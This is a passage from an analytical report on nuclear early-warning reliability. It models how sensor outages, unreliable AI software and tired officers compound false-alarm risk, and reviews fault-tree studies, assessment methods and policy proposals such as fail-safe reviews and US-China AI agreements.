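Only the last row of the table assumes that the missing radar also makes the software worse, raising its figure from 0.15 to 0.4. The software still displays its answer with high confidence, so the officers are more likely to accept it, and their figure rises from 0.2 to 0.5. The resulting rate is 0.06, nearly seven times what multiplying the teams' ratios would predict and almost 70 times the sum of their separate findings.

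No team could discover the 0.4 or the 0.5 by testing its own part alone. The software's testers would have to run it without the radar, and anyone testing the officers would have to show them output the software produced without the radar. This is the most troublesome form of the interaction effect, because it cannot be calculated from the separate test results.

These rates apply only while the faults last. Suppose all three are present for 1 per cent of the year, a little under four days, and the chain is healthy the rest of the time. The healthy days contribute 0.000025 false reports a year and the faulty days 0.0006, so the faulty days account for about 96 per cent of the risk, but an inspection on a random day would probably find nothing wrong.

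By the same arithmetic, a 30-day crisis with all three faults and their interactions would carry only about a 0.5 per cent chance of a false attack report if serious false alerts continued at one a year. At ten a year, the chance would be about 5 per cent.

A crisis could cause all three faults at once. Fighting may damage radars and leave the remaining sensors collecting unfamiliar data while officers work long shifts. Hersman and colleagues expect that leaders might also refuse to use some surveillance systems in a crisis for fear of provoking the other side, leaving gaps in their own information.

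### Running the model the other way

Interactions between the stages can also make the chain safer. Suppose the radar is out, but the software passes only 0.01 of false alerts instead of 0.05, without missing more real attacks. The rate falls from 0.00075 to 0.00015. If the officers also know that the radar is out and become more sceptical, accepting only 0.01 of the alerts that reach them, the rate falls to 0.00003, almost as low as with every sensor working.

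Better software could also make officers less careful. If they learned that it was nearly always right and began to accept a quarter of the alerts it passed, the rate would return to 0.00075. The improvement therefore depends both on the software performing well without the radar and on the officers continuing to check it.

### A second alert before the first is resolved

The model so far treats alerts one at a time, but another may arrive while staff are still working on the last. If alerts arrive independently at an average rate λ and each takes a time τ to resolve, the chance of this is:

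P(another alert arrives) = 1 − exp(−λτ)

American records give a rough idea of both quantities. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, use data from 1977 to 1983, when NORAD held between 43 and 255 conferences a year to evaluate possible threats. Their model takes 3.5 minutes as the most likely average time for resolving one. Missing sensors would lengthen this, because staff would have to find out in some slower way what the sensor would have shown. The table compares 3.5 minutes with an invented figure of 10:

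| Alerts | Chance of overlap if each takes 3.5 minutes | If each takes 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 255 a year, the highest recorded rate | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 10 a day (invented) | 2.4% | 6.7% |
| 10 an hour (invented) | 44% | 81% |

Alerts rarely overlap at peacetime rates. Overlaps become common only when alerts arrive much faster, and each extra minute of checking then adds more to the chance of one. The formula probably underestimates how often alerts overlap, because real alerts tend to cluster. A solar storm or a failing chip may produce several within minutes.

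Overlapping alerts divide the staff's attention, and they can also seem to confirm each other. Bracken's *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* gives an example from November 1956, when Britain and France were attacking Egypt and Soviet forces were suppressing an uprising in Hungary. In one night, American commanders received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there, and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. General Andrew Goodpaster, at the White House, reportedly feared that the reports might trigger NATO's war plan, which called for all-out nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

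The reported jets were a flock of swans. The fighters were a much smaller group than reported, escorting the Syrian president. The bomber had a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. The events were unrelated, but people took their timing as evidence that they were connected. Bracken points out that warning systems now watch far more places and kinds of activity, so they will pick up more coincidences. Extra sensors help to refute a false alert, but they also give people more unrelated events to connect by mistake.

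### Alarms that outlast the time to decide

A slow check is most dangerous when leaders must decide before it is finished. Barrett and colleagues assume that resolution times follow an exponential distribution, in which most alarms end quickly and a few last much longer. If y is the average time to resolve an alarm and w is the time available, then:

P(still unresolved) = exp(−w/y)

Their values for w depend on the launch policy. In this literature, launch under attack means that both satellites and radars must report an attack before leaders consider launching. Launch on warning, used more narrowly than usual, means that a report from one type of sensor is enough. This gives leaders more time to decide because they don't have to wait for the second sensor, but it lets through more false alarms.

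The times below are the most likely values in an appendix by Barrett and colleagues, who took them from 1980s work. The doubled average resolution time, 7 minutes, is an invented figure that represents the effect of a missing sensor.

| Apparent attack | Policy | Minutes to decide | Unresolved if the average is 3.5 minutes | If it is 7 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missile at the United States | Launch on warning | 20.25 | 0.3% | 5.5% |
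| Intercontinental missile at the United States | Launch under attack | 15.25 | 1.3% | 11% |
| Intercontinental missile at Russia | Launch under attack | 11 | 4.3% | 21% |
| Submarine missile at the United States | Launch on warning | 3.25 | 40% | 63% |

Doubling the average time for a check replaces each probability with its square root, so the rarest case grows by the largest factor, about 18, from 0.3 to 5.5 per cent. A missing sensor that only doubled the time checks take could do far more than twice the harm. For a submarine missile, the situation is bad even with every sensor working.

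Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) used a model of this kind in *Accidental Nuclear War*. They concluded that short flight times would leave the superpowers almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they adopted launch on warning, and that both would probably feel forced to adopt it in a serious crisis. A false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would then occur about half the time during a lengthy crisis.

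The table shows how a small chance per conference can add up to one that large. In the median year of the seven, NORAD held 149 conferences, a rate that would bring about 12 in a 30-day crisis. If each had a 5.5 per cent chance of outlasting the time to decide, there would be roughly an even chance that at least one did. Wallace and colleagues arrived at their figure differently, but the mechanism is similar. A longer crisis is riskier for the same reason. In Schram's formal model of deterrence, in *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, a longer conventional war is more likely to lead to an accidental nuclear exchange.

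In *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (1985), Marsh, an American naval officer, criticised earlier work by Sennott and Crissey. They had counted every conference to evaluate a possible threat as a false alarm, and had assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if a conference took too long to resolve. Marsh objected that the number of conferences could rise simply because sensors improved, the Soviet Union tested more missiles or commanders changed the criteria for calling a conference.

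These are good objections to a precise estimate, but they weaken the comparison between policies less, because Marsh also found accidental war significantly more likely under launch on warning, and not very probable under launch under attack. The 50 per cent figure is the chance of a severe enough alarm, not of a war. Wallace told Peace Magazine in 1986 that a single unconfirmed warning could cause a war in a crisis, but only if leaders already had some reason to expect an attack.

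### When the other side reacts

A nuclear-armed rival watches the first side's forces and may respond to its precautions. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation describes how a false alarm could grow in this way:

1. A false alert leads one country to prepare its forces while staff check the information.
2. The other country detects the preparations and prepares its own forces.
3. The first country detects that response, which seems to confirm the original alert.
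4. It prepares further, and the cycle repeats.

Once the cycle reaches the third step, better sensors may no longer help. A working radar could have shown that the original alert was false, but the rival's preparations are real and every sensor will correctly detect them, so the mistake is now about why the rival is preparing.

Whether the cycle dies out depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose each answers any step by the other with one g times as large. If the first country's initial step has size 1, its steps add up to:

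1 + g² + g⁴ + … = 1/(1 − g²), if g is less than 1

If each side answers with half the force of the other's move, the total is 1.33. At nine-tenths of the force, it is more than 5. At equal or greater force, the total grows without limit. A disturbance that would have faded could therefore keep growing if both sides became modestly more nervous.

Nobody has measured g, and it may not be constant. Hersman and colleagues write that decision-makers have few tools for understanding how nuclear-armed adversaries perceive new surveillance technology or its risks. Each side must guess how the other will see its precautions.

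Bracken argues that intelligence systems have in some respects joined American and Soviet forces into "a single gigantic nuclear system". His main example of the two sides reacting to each other is from April 1978, when two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. The United States raised the alert level at several bomber bases and moved aircraft to other airfields, partly to show Moscow that it had noticed. Soviet intelligence apparently detected this almost at once, and the submarines soon withdrew.

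This is good evidence that each side could see and answer the other's moves quickly. But the American reaction calmed the situation, which is evidence that such reactions do not always escalate. Bracken thinks peacetime is safer, and that on high alert each side would be more likely to read precautions as threats. He bases this mainly on Europe in 1914, where mobilisation plans triggered one another. The comparison is suggestive but does not give a probability.

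Parts of the loop also appeared in the false warnings of 1979 and 1980. Bracken writes that ten American and Canadian-based fighters took off during the 1979 alarm, and the National Security Archive has published documents on Soviet diplomatic reactions to the alarms. Diplomatic reactions are far milder than a military alert, though these alarms were also short.

An older model, by Bereanu, left out human judgement. As Marsh describes it, an American alarm automatically triggers the American launch system, which triggers the Soviet warning system and then the Soviet launch system. Marsh rejected the model because people check the information at many points. The worked example suggests that both are partly right, because people do interrupt the chain, but how often depends on the evidence and the time they have.

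### The fault tree of 2013

The three-stage model does not estimate the real risk. Barrett and colleagues tried to estimate it with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from a disaster and works back through the combinations of events that could cause it. Their model multiplies the probabilities of events that must all happen, and adds the rates of events when any one of them would be enough.

The disaster they consider is an inadvertent nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia launches because it wrongly believes it is under attack. In calm times, this normally requires two types of sensor to report an attack, officials to raise the alarm to a conference that includes the president, and leaders to decide to launch. In a crisis, one unresolved alarm from a single type of sensor may also reach that conference. Terrorists could cause another kind of false alarm by setting off a nuclear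 weapon that one country mistakes for an attack by the other.

Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the researchers gave each a range and ran the model 10,000 times with different values:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an American–Russian crisis | 0 to 6% a year, most likely 2% | Between one and three possible cases in 50 years |
| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
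| Conferences to evaluate possible threats | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| More serious threat assessment conferences | None or two a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false report in calm times | One in three on average | One case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995 |
| The same chance in a crisis | One in two on average | No cases |

They worked out the results twice, because analysts disagree about whether leaders would ever believe a false alarm when relations were calm:

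| Yearly chance of inadvertent war | If leaders might launch in calm times | If they would launch only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Median | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| 90 per cent range | 0.0002 to 0.07 | 0.00001 to 0.05 |

The median of 0.009 equals the invented rate for three faults in the worked example only by coincidence, since the median is for launches and the invented rate is for false reports. The ranges are more informative than the medians, and Barrett and colleagues advise giving more weight to the ranges and overall trends. The top of the first range is 350 times the bottom, and the top of the second is 5,000 times the bottom.

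The estimated chances of a launch are especially doubtful. No leader has ever launched on a false warning, so the researchers used a standard formula for events that have not happened. With only one past case, it gives an average of one in three. That figure reflects the lack of data and is not evidence that leaders are that likely to launch. If the true figure for calm times were one in 100, the calm-time part of the mean would be about 33 times smaller.

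Crises are the model's real-world counterpart to the few bad days in the worked example. Its inputs imply that crises take up an average of only about 14 hours a year, yet they account for about half of the mean risk. A crisis changes several parts of the tree together, because leaders then need less evidence, may count an unresolved alarm as an attack and are assumed to be more willing to launch.

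Launch policy makes a large difference too. The researchers tested what would happen if missile submarines stayed so far from the other country's coast that their missiles took as long to arrive as land-based ones. They also tested lowering the alert level half the time, assuming that a country would not launch on a false warning during those periods.

| Change in policy | Median if leaders might launch in calm times | Median if they would launch only in a crisis |
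|---|---|---|
| None | 0.009 | 0.003 |
| One country moves its submarines away | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Both countries move them | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Both lower their alert level half of the time | 0.005 | 0.001 |

Moving the submarines gives staff more time to resolve false alarms but leaves their number unchanged, which is why the effect is greatest when the risk comes entirely from crises. The result for lower alert levels follows almost directly from the assumption that a country cannot be provoked half of the time, which cuts the risk by about half. Cutting the number of false alarms helps less than one might expect, partly because of an artefact of the model. When its estimate is based on fewer past alarms, it gives a higher chance that officials will take the next one seriously.

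The tree covers only some of the ways faults can combine. It treats the inputs as unrelated, apart from a few stated connections. In the tree, a damaged sensor does not make software less reliable, and neither country's precautions make a crisis more likely. The researchers think the total could be too low because many failure modes are missing, although they consider some of their inputs too high.

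The analyst Martin Hellman had put the risk of a nuclear war between the two countries from all causes at around 1 per cent a year, close to the median here. This match is weaker support than it seems, because Barrett and colleagues took their estimate of the chance of a crisis from him. Hellman's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* describes the method as promising but hard to transfer from nuclear power to deterrence. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) covers 14 interrelated scenarios but does not give a probability.

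### Technologies that encourage restraint

In *Nuclear decision-making, complexity and emerging and disruptive technologies* (2022), Durkalec, Péczeli and Radzinsky of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, examine how new technologies interact. They complain that most studies examine one technology at a time, such as AI or space weapons, although armed forces will adopt several together. Their study follows a regional war through five decisions, from whether to make a nuclear threat to whether to begin an all-out nuclear war.

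They conclude that some combinations of technologies could lead to nuclear use, while others could encourage restraint. Better sensors and software might help leaders tell a real attack from a false alarm and give them longer to deliberate. In the worked model, this would lower the probabilities at several stages, and the improvements would multiply as the faults do. Halving all three original probabilities would cut the rate of false reports to an eighth.

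The same combination may have a different effect later in a war. By then, some equipment will have been destroyed or used up, and leaders will have seen how well the rest performs. Officers whose software had mistaken several conventional raids for something worse might well stop trusting it.

Durkalec and colleagues add that political, legal, moral and emotional considerations may matter more than any technology. Their conclusions come from reasoning through scenarios, so they cannot show whether restraint or escalation is more likely. But they give a good reason not to assume that every interaction makes matters worse.

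### Which links have evidence behind them

The links in the worked model and its extensions rest on very different kinds of evidence:

| Link | Evidence | How firm it is |
|---|---|---|
| A missing sensor leaves more false alerts unrefuted | Follows from probability; working sensors exposed the false attacks of 1979 and 1980 | Strong |
| A missing sensor makes the software worse | Machine learning often does badly on unfamiliar data; no public test of warning software | Plausible, size unknown |
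| Confident output sways officers | Experiments on automation bias, mostly with the public | Moderate, untested on watch crews |
| A missing sensor slows the checking | Follows from how staff confirm alerts; no published times | Plausible, size unknown |
| An outage in a crisis looks like an attack | Accounts of Cold War procedures | Fairly strong for that period |
| Rivals detect and answer each other's precautions | The submarines and bombers of 1978 | Documented, but it ended calmly |
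| Those reactions build up to nuclear use | Comparison with 1914 | Conjecture |

There is evidence that an outage can itself raise suspicion of an attack, whereas in the worked model a missing radar only removes a check. The appendix by Barrett and colleagues quotes Bruce Blair's finding that NORAD worried about sabotage and was prepared to treat an unexplained outage in a nuclear crisis as a positive sign of attack. It also cites a Russian source for the claim that an attack on key parts of the warning system could justify considering a first strike in a crisis.

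War games provide some evidence for another link, between vulnerable communications and weaker human control. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, players feared that an enemy could disable their nuclear command, which encouraged them to delegate launch authority in advance or automate it. A state that did this in a real crisis would remove one check in the chain because another part had become unreliable. The study found a greater danger in players' overconfidence about their own cyberattacks, a factor the three-stage model does not include.

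The largest jump in the worked example, from 0.009 to 0.06, depends on the links between sensor, software and officer, and there is no public measurement of the three together. Researchers who study AI and nuclear escalation often acknowledge this. Maas, Matteucci and Cooke, who study global catastrophic risks, describe six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely and call all six hypothetical.

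The step from a false report to a launch has the least historical evidence of any in the chain. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one case in which a warning system's false indications led an American or Russian leader to consider an immediate nuclear response. This happened in 1995, after Norway launched a research rocket, and Yeltsin did not order a nuclear strike.

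## How to assess and reduce the joint risk

Six hazards make 15 pairs and 57 combinations of two or more. The number of combinations for n hazards is 2ⁿ − n − 1, so ten hazards make 1,013 and twenty make more than a million. American NC3 has about 200 separate systems, which make about 19,900 pairs, not counting larger combinations. Analysts can't test every combination, so they have to choose which ones to test.

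### Choosing which combinations to examine

One way to choose is to write down, for each hazard, which data it affects, which equipment it involves and which safeguard someone cited when accepting it. A pair needs a joint assessment if both hazards affect the same input, if both involve the same component, or if one hazard weakens the safeguard against the other. Here is such a list for an invented warning centre:

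| Hazard | Safeguard cited when someone accepted it |
|---|---|
| Radar out of service | Software estimates the missing data |
| Software unreliable on unfamiliar data | Officers check its output |
| Officers tired | Software filters out most false alerts |
| Sun glare on the infrared satellite | Radar refutes false alerts |
| Main message link down | Backup link, which runs on the standby generator |
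| Standby generator broken | Mains power |

Only four of the 15 pairs are connected: glare and radar, radar and software, software and officers, and the message link and generator. The first four hazards in the table form a chain, so analysts should also consider them three or four at a time. The chain has 11 combinations of two or more hazards, and the link and generator add one, which reduces the number of combinations to assess from 57 to 12.

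The list can include only known connections. In 1961 SAC believed its lines to NORAD were independent, so such a list would probably have left out the relay station in Colorado. Analysts can also start from a possible cause, such as a solar storm, a software update or a conventional war, and ask which of the six hazards it would produce.

A method from software testing can screen for harmful pairs of hazards with fewer tests. If each of six hazards is either present or absent, six well-chosen tests can cover all four combinations of present and absent for every pair. One test has no hazards, and the other five have three or four each. But a bad result does not show which hazards caused it, and six tests are far too few to detect an error that happens once in fifty cases. They can also miss a failure that requires three particular hazards.

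### Fault trees and event trees

Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose analysing AI in nuclear command with fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster, and event trees, which work forwards from a first mistake. Their example of an event tree begins when an AI system "hallucinates", reporting threat data that does not exist. Backup systems may correct the data, or operators may catch the mistake by checking the original sensor reports. If both fail, the false data can lead to a recommendation to strike.

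Saltini and Pan give no probabilities for the branches, so the figures below are invented. In the right-hand column, one in ten of the errors that get past the backup also gets past the operators for the same reason, perhaps because the supposedly original reports passed through the same software.

| Step | Independent failures | With a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| AI system reports a threat that does not exist | 0.1 a year | 0.1 a year |
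| Backup systems fail to correct it | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Operators fail to catch it | 0.01 | 0.109 |
| Leaders launch | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Mistaken launches | 1 in 20 million years | 1 in 1.8 million years |

Saltini and Pan suggest that states could agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10 million a year. The risk in the first column meets that limit, although this single type of error takes up half of it. The risk in the second column is more than five times the limit. The difference comes entirely from the shared cause, which an analyst could easily leave out.

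The idea of a risk limit comes from civil nuclear power. In 1986 the American regulator set a benchmark of less than one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Regulators increasingly specify the result they want and let the operator decide how to achieve it. The American regulator illustrates this with a rule that a parachute must open above 5,000 feet, whether the skydiver pulls a cord or a device opens it automatically. States with very different command systems could in principle accept the same limit and each decide how to meet it.

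It is hard to show that a system meets the proposed limit of 1 in 10 million. Reactor engineers have failure records from many plants, but estimates for nuclear command are very uncertain. Barrett and colleagues used a fault tree to estimate the yearly chance of inadvertent war at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 20, assuming leaders would launch on a false warning only in a crisis. Even the lower figure is 100 times the proposed limit. The estimate and the limit measure somewhat different things, but an estimate this uncertain could not show that a system meets the limit.

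*Technological complexity and risk reduction* (Pogrebna, Paul and colleagues, 2025) goes further and calls probabilistic analysis ill-suited to nuclear brinkmanship, because there are few past cases, researchers disagree about what counts as a crisis, and statistical models cannot adequately capture leaders' biases. Saltini and Pan accept that the method is weak on human and organisational failures, and that states may be unable to estimate the risk confidently. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little a promise of human control guarantees.

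The trees are more reliable for comparing two designs. In the example, nobody knows how often leaders would launch on a false report, but that figure is the same in both columns, so it does not affect the ratio between them.

### Looking for dangers when nothing has broken

Analysts use Nancy Leveson's system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to find accidents that can happen even when every component works as designed. They first name the losses they want to prevent, then draw a diagram of who controls what and what information each controller receives. For every action a controller can take, they ask when it would be unsafe and why the controller might take it anyway.

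In a warning centre, one such action is telling national leaders that there is high confidence in a report of attack. STPA considers four ways an action can be unsafe:

| How the action can be unsafe | In the warning centre |
|---|---|
| Someone takes it when they should not | An officer declares high confidence when the radar is out and the only support for the satellite alert is the software's estimate |
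| Nobody takes it when they should | An officer withholds it although a satellite and a working radar both report an attack |
| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | An officer declares high confidence before finding out why the radar is silent |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The declaration stands after the radar returns and shows nothing |

A careful officer might make the mistake in the first row because the display uses the same symbol for an estimated track and a real one. The outage notice may have gone to the maintenance office and never reached the watch. Or the checklist may require two sources without specifying that both must be sensors. No equipment has failed in any of these cases, so a fault tree built from component failures would probably miss them. Each explanation suggests a requirement, such as a separate symbol for estimated tracks or outage notices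 that go directly to the watch officer.

It is useful to compare the first two rows, because a strict rule against false declarations could make officers withhold true ones. But STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show which of the two dangers is greater. It also depends on a complete diagram. If analysts leave out the technician who schedules radar repairs, they will not find the problems that begin with that technician's work. For a system the size of American NC3, the list of unsafe actions could be enormous, and analysts would have to rank them by judgement.

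### Exercises with several things wrong

Exercises can measure what analysts using the other methods have to assume, such as how often officers accept a high-confidence estimate that software produced with radar data missing. Testers would cut the radar data partway through a simulated night, run the real software on the remaining data, and give the result to a crew near the end of a long shift.

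To separate the effects of three impairments, testers would need eight conditions, one for each combination from none to all three. At 50 difficult cases per condition, a crew handling ten cases a day would take 40 days to complete all 400. With 50 cases, testers could measure an error rate of 20 per cent to within about 11 percentage points. That is precise enough to distinguish 20 per cent from 50 per cent, the two rates for impaired officers in the worked model, but not 5 per cent from 10 per cent.

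Crews in an exercise also expect something to happen. Inserting occasional test cases into ordinary shifts would be more realistic, but it could cause another false alarm like the one in 1979.

Pogrebna and colleagues favour "digital twins", virtual models that receive continuous updates from the real systems they represent. The European Leadership Network (ELN), a group of current and former European leaders, tested an early prototype with experts between October 2024 and February 2025. Users could replay an old false alarm and change one condition, such as the accuracy of the intelligence. This would make it easy to try many combinations of conditions.

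However, a replay is only as accurate as the historical account it uses. Pogrebna and colleagues describe the Soviet alarm of 1983 as a radar misinterpretation, but the false reports came from satellites, and radar did not confirm them. A twin built on that description would leave out the check that worked. Pogrebna and colleagues also warn that states could use the models to plan nuclear wars, and that rivals would suspect them of doing so. A live connection to the command system would add another route for faults to spread.

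### Three proposals for nuclear systems

The fail-safe review is the only one of the three main proposals that a government is known to have carried out. It is a periodic, independent examination of a country's nuclear weapons and related systems, meant to prevent accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. According to the European Leadership Network's *Global nuclear fail safe meeting summaries and related documents*, former senator Sam Nunn proposed in March 2020 that all nuclear-armed states conduct one. Nunn co-founded the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. Congress ordered an American review in December 2021.

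That review ended in 2024 with a briefing to Congress, according to NTI's *Advancing Nuclear Fail-Safe Reviews*. NTI has since held workshops with officials and experts from China, France, Britain, India and Pakistan. Pogrebna and colleagues reported that, as of April 2025, none of the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty had done its own review.

NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to conduct a new fail-safe review that takes account of AI. NTI doubts that reviewers can still assume, as they could in earlier reviews, that systems behave largely as designed, that people remain central to decisions and that engineers can test the technology adequately. It also points out that AI may influence nuclear decisions through intelligence analysis and cyber operations,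 which a review of the launch system alone would not cover.

A government can begin a review without negotiating with anyone, and it need not show a rival the results. This makes reviews practical, but outsiders cannot judge them. NTI's examples of fail-safe measures are coded locks on weapons, physical safety switches and a rule that no single person can launch. These measures guard against accidents with weapons or unauthorised launches, but they would not stop a president from giving a valid order because of a false warning. An AI-informed review would therefore have to examine the warning chain as well.

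The second proposal is an American standard for assessing AI before it enters the nuclear system. Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* says that simpler forms of AI already work in areas that include early-warning sensors. It calls for three kinds of test:

- how often a model invents information, using data close to what it would meet in service
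- whether operators trust it too much, including when they are tired, distracted or under pressure
- how the model and its operators behave under simulated attack

STRATCOM, the Pentagon's nuclear and policy offices, its research agency DARPA, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, would write the standard together. STRATCOM and the Pentagon's AI office would apply it. DARPA and the AI office would also join the Nuclear Weapons Council, where the Pentagon and the Department of Energy make joint decisions about the arsenal.

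There is no public sign that the government has adopted this plan, though in 2024 General Cotton, then head of STRATCOM, called for research into the cascading effects of AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a February 2026 meeting also saw considerable room for policy to reduce the dangers. The test with tired operators comes close to a joint assessment because it changes the people and the software together, but a system could still meet the standard by passing three separate tests. Repeating all three tests with a sensor missing would address the problem more directly.

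ELN's proposal deals most explicitly with combinations of technologies. In *Technological Complexity and Risk Reduction*, Bianco and Paul (2024) set out a Guardrails and Self-Assessment Framework that covers AI, drones and other autonomous systems, anti-satellite weapons, deepfakes, cyber operations and quantum technology. They consider the six together because they expect the joint effect to exceed the sum of the separate ones. They sort 15 risks into those that come from the technology itself, those that arise when people operate it, and strategic ones such as a loss of trust between states.

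The framework's "guardrails" for these risks are assessments, training, good practices and public pledges. It also has a checklist of open questions for governments that prefer to assess themselves privately. Bianco and Paul want nuclear-armed states to begin immediately and on their own. They also propose a working group of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members, and suggest that NATO's existing advisory group on new technologies lead similar work in the alliance. No government is publicly known to have completed the checklist.

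Some of the 15 risks come from combining technologies. Deepfakes and hacking together, for example, can make it hard to tell whether a reported threat is genuine. Many others, such as software malfunction or poor training, would appear in any assessment of a single technology. The framework is a good prompt for discussion, but a team using it would still have to work out which pairs share a component in its own warning centre.

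### Changes inside the warning centre

Keeping sensors and software independent makes it less likely that one fault will affect them all. Each type of sensor would have at least one route to the command posts that bypasses the program that combines the data. Such links showed that the attack warnings of 1979 and 1980 were false. Complete separation would reduce accuracy, because combining raw data can reveal a faint track that no sensor would report alone. Running both combined and separate routes costs more, and staff need time to resolve disagreements between them. Extra routes also add parts that can interact unexpectedly, as Perrow warned. Still, a second check on the main display is worth an occasional disagreement.

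Displays that show which inputs are missing would make officers less likely to mistake an estimate for an observation. This is probably the cheapest measure. But a large network nearly always has something out of service, and officers may learn to ignore a permanent warning. Software could show the warning only when the missing sensor would change the answer. In the calm-weather example, the display might give a 1 per cent chance of attack and add that a working radar would have raised it to 91 per cent or lowered it to 1 in 10,000. Security officers may resist such displays because more people would learn where the gaps are.

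A government could also lower its alert posture when sensors are out. It might take some missiles off alert, or decide in advance not to launch on warning until the second type of sensor is back. Either would stop a doubtful report from leading straight to an irreversible act. But an enemy could then remove the option to launch on warning by blinding a radar. Putting missiles back on alert during a crisis could also alarm a rival. Changing only the launch rule avoids that alarm because the rival can't see the change, but it also can't reassure a rival who doesn't know about it.

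### The case for prompt launch

More time to decide helps at every stage because staff can repair a sensor, question the software's output or wait for a second report. The surest way to gain that time is to give up launch on warning, though supporters of prompt launch have a serious argument against doing so.

Missiles in silos are at known locations, so an enemy with enough accurate warheads might hope to destroy most of them. If the enemy expects the missiles to be launched before its warheads arrive, attacking them looks pointless. On this view, the option to launch that early prevents attacks even if no leader ever uses it, and giving it up might tempt an enemy to attack in a desperate crisis. Giving it up could also leave a president with far fewer weapons after an attack.

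Critics reply that submarines at sea would survive an attack on silos and could retaliate. This argument is strong for the United States and stronger for Britain, which keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines. It is weaker for a state with few or noisy submarines. AI could weaken it for everyone. The Federation of American Scientists memo warns that AI able to find or track other countries' nuclear forces could make those countries doubt their ability to retaliate. They would then have more reason to want prompt launch, while their own warning systems might depend on less familiar software.

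Suppose the option of prompt launch adds a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a mistaken launch. If a mistaken war and a deliberate one would be equally bad, the option makes the country safer only if it lowers the yearly chance of deliberate attack by more than 1 in 10,000. Nobody can measure either figure, but having submarines that can retaliate reduces how much prompt launch adds to deterrence, and an impaired warning chain makes a mistaken launch more likely. The case for prompt launch is therefore weakest when a state has a secure submarine force and a sensor out of service.

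A less drastic way to gain decision time is to keep missile submarines far from the rival's coast, which lowered the estimated risk in the model by Barrett and colleagues. Compliance would be hard to verify, however, because submarines depend on their locations staying secret.

### Restraint and communication between rivals

If states agreed not to attack warning sensors, fewer sensors would fail in a war and leaders would have less reason to treat an outage as the start of a nuclear strike. But these satellites and radars also guide missile defences and help conventional forces, so an attacker would be giving up militarily useful targets. A ban on cyberattacks would be hard to verify, because an intruder who is only spying may look much like one preparing to disable the system. And an agreement among nuclear powers would not have bound Ukraine when its drones struck Armavir, or Iran when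 it hit the radar in Qatar.

Hotlines could interrupt the cycle in which each side reacts to the other's precautions. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. A leader can use a hotline to explain why bombers are moving, or to ask about an unexpected launch. But a government that was attacking would also claim the launch was an accident. A denial alone is therefore weak evidence, although details that the other side can check can make it more persuasive.

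Launch notification partly avoids this problem because the message comes before anyone is alarmed. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches, including the launch and impact areas, so radar crews can compare a missile's track with the announcement. An attacker could try to disguise a first shot as an announced test, but one missile on a published path would be a poor way to begin a large attack. The notice must also reach the radar crews and any classification software they use. In 1995 Norway told Russia about a research rocket launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews.

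### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed in Lima "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Saltini and Pan note that the United States, Britain and France had made a similar declaration in 2022. Messmer describes the Lima statement as an agreement to keep AI out of launch decisions and wants all nuclear-armed states to join it. The statement's wording is narrower, because it does not exclude AI from any stage before the decision. Saltini and Pan add that there is no simple way to verify such a commitment.

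American law has a similar limit. Section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not weaken the rule that carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use takes "positive human actions". The policy concerns how people carry out the decision. If faulty software led a president to believe that an attack was under way, and officers carried out the resulting order by hand, everyone would have complied with the policy. NTI (2025) reports concern among its scientific advisers that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient.

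In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on regular talks about AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that Washington calls the technology "super intelligence" and Beijing calls it AI. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, the White House did not say when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would disclose.

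The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents might help in a nuclear emergency. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then need a shared threshold for notifying each other. Using the channel for military software would also be difficult, because a government that suspected its warning system was malfunctioning would have to admit this to a rival within minutes, possibly during a confrontation and before its own engineers were sure.

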